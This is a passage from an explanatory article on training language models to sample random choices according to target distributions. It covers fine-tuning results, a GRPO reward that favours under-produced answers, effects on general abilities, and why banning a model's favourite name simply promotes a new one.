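Before training, Gemma answered "Anya" about 40% of the time, and both Gemma and Llama-2 returned 5, not 7, in more than 60% of draws. After training, the numbers were almost uniformly distributed. The names were less varied than a real sample of the same size, which had an effective number of names of about 620. But most of the names the models produced were not among the 200 they had trained on, so they had not simply memorised a longer list.

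The effect carried over to tasks left out of training. The researchers trained each model on five kinds of random choice, such as fruits, dates and occupations, and tested it on a sixth. Variety increased in every case, though for fruits and African countries it increased considerably less than when training had included that task.

Llama-2 also wrote 1,000 short biographies of fictional people. After training on all six kinds of choice, but not on biographies, it used the name Evelyn 11 times, down from 284. No other name became as common as Evelyn had been. The most common first name was now Luna, with 32 uses, down from 155. The six training tasks included choosing first names, so the biographies did not test the model on wholly unfamiliar material.

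Another version of Llama-2 was trained on biographical details with a balanced mix of genders, birth years and birthplaces. Its outputs became balanced in those respects, and no first name appeared more than 14 times. But architect replaced astronaut as the favourite profession, with 140 of the 1,000 people, compared with 211 astronauts from the original model. The researchers do not describe the professions in the training examples as balanced.

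### Rewarding answers that appear too rarely

Reinforcement learning can also aim at a distribution, if the reward for an answer depends on how often the model gives it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, built such a reward into GRPO, which favours answers that score above their group's average. Scoring the group as a whole would not work, because every answer would then be exactly average. Each answer i in the group, with outcome x(i), instead receives

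A(i) = 2 × (q(x(i)) − p̂₋ᵢ(x(i)))

where q is the target probability of that outcome and p̂₋ᵢ is its share among the other answers in the group. The reward is positive for an outcome that the model gives too rarely and negative for one that it gives too often. The share leaves out answer i itself because counting it would add a slight pressure towards fewer outcomes.

The main example is a biased coin that should land heads with probability 0.005. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 0.678, so a group of 64 answers would typically contain 43 heads and 21 tails. For each heads answer, 42 of the other 63 answers are also heads, so its reward is 2 × (0.005 − 0.667), or about −1.32. Each tails answer gets 2 × (0.995 − 0.317), or about 1.36. After training, the probability of heads was 0.041, still about eight times the target, but the total variation distance from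 the target had fallen from 0.673 to 0.036.

This example also shows how a target differs from a general push for variety. The model's answers to the coin prompt were too evenly spread, and the reward concentrated them. With a uniform target, the same formula would spread them out. The reward for an answer falls as that answer becomes more common, much as the running count in speculative naming penalises Kaelen. Ordinary rewards lack this correction. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment, 1 and 2 earned equal rewards, yet most runs settled on a single number.

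Arabi and colleagues tested the trained model on 100 targets from five types of distribution that were not in its training. They measured excess TV, the total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. The median fell from 0.589 to 0.376, so a large error remained. Choosing the best temperature for each target lowered the median only to 0.478, even though that choice used knowledge of the answer.

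They also trained the same small model with the loss from the 2024 study. This loss fitted the training targets better than their own method and reached 0.406 on the new targets, but it damaged the model's other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 58% to 48%, and the score on an instruction-following test fell from 51% to 28%. Neither score changed much with the new reward. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues had reported no substantial loss of ability in their larger models, which they trained for at most 50 steps, adjusting less than 0.1% of the weights. The damage may therefore depend on how the developer applies the loss.

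Both methods require a finite set of outcomes and a target probability for each. That suits coins, dice and survey answers, but not stories, because nobody can list every possible story and give each one a target probability.

### What displacement shows about the cause

Sharpening can account for Hemlock, Veyra and Zorvath, but an explanation that applies only to Elara, such as a character in *Star Wars: The Old Republic*, can't. Suppose a developer bans the first of three equally good names, whose reference probabilities are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.01. With the fifth-power sharpening described earlier, the second name is then about 33,000 times as likely as the third, so it becomes the new favourite although nothing about it has changed. Particular sources may still determine which name ranks first, but removing that name doesn't remove the sharpening.

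Training on one kind of random choice also made other kinds more varied. This suggests that many of the favourites come from a general tendency to give one dominant answer. If each favourite had a separate cause, training on numbers and dates should have little effect on which fruits the model names.

Displacement doesn't show which stage of training created that tendency. Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples could produce the same steep ranking of names as preference tuning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also compared strategies on finished chat models, without matched base models. Banning a base model's favourite name would presumably produce a new favourite too, but it should lead by less if the base model's distribution is flatter.

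Ban lists change the prompt as well as removing names, which further weakens the evidence from them. Llama may have produced Zorvath because it was told to avoid familiar names, not because Zorvath came next in its original order. The backtracking method in *Antislop* would allow a cleaner experiment, since it blocks a name without mentioning it. Researchers could apply it to the saved versions of OLMo 3, block the 20 most common names at each training stage, and measure the next most common name's share. A jump in that share after supervised fine-tuning would suggest that the examples caused it, while a jump after DPO would suggest that the preferences did.
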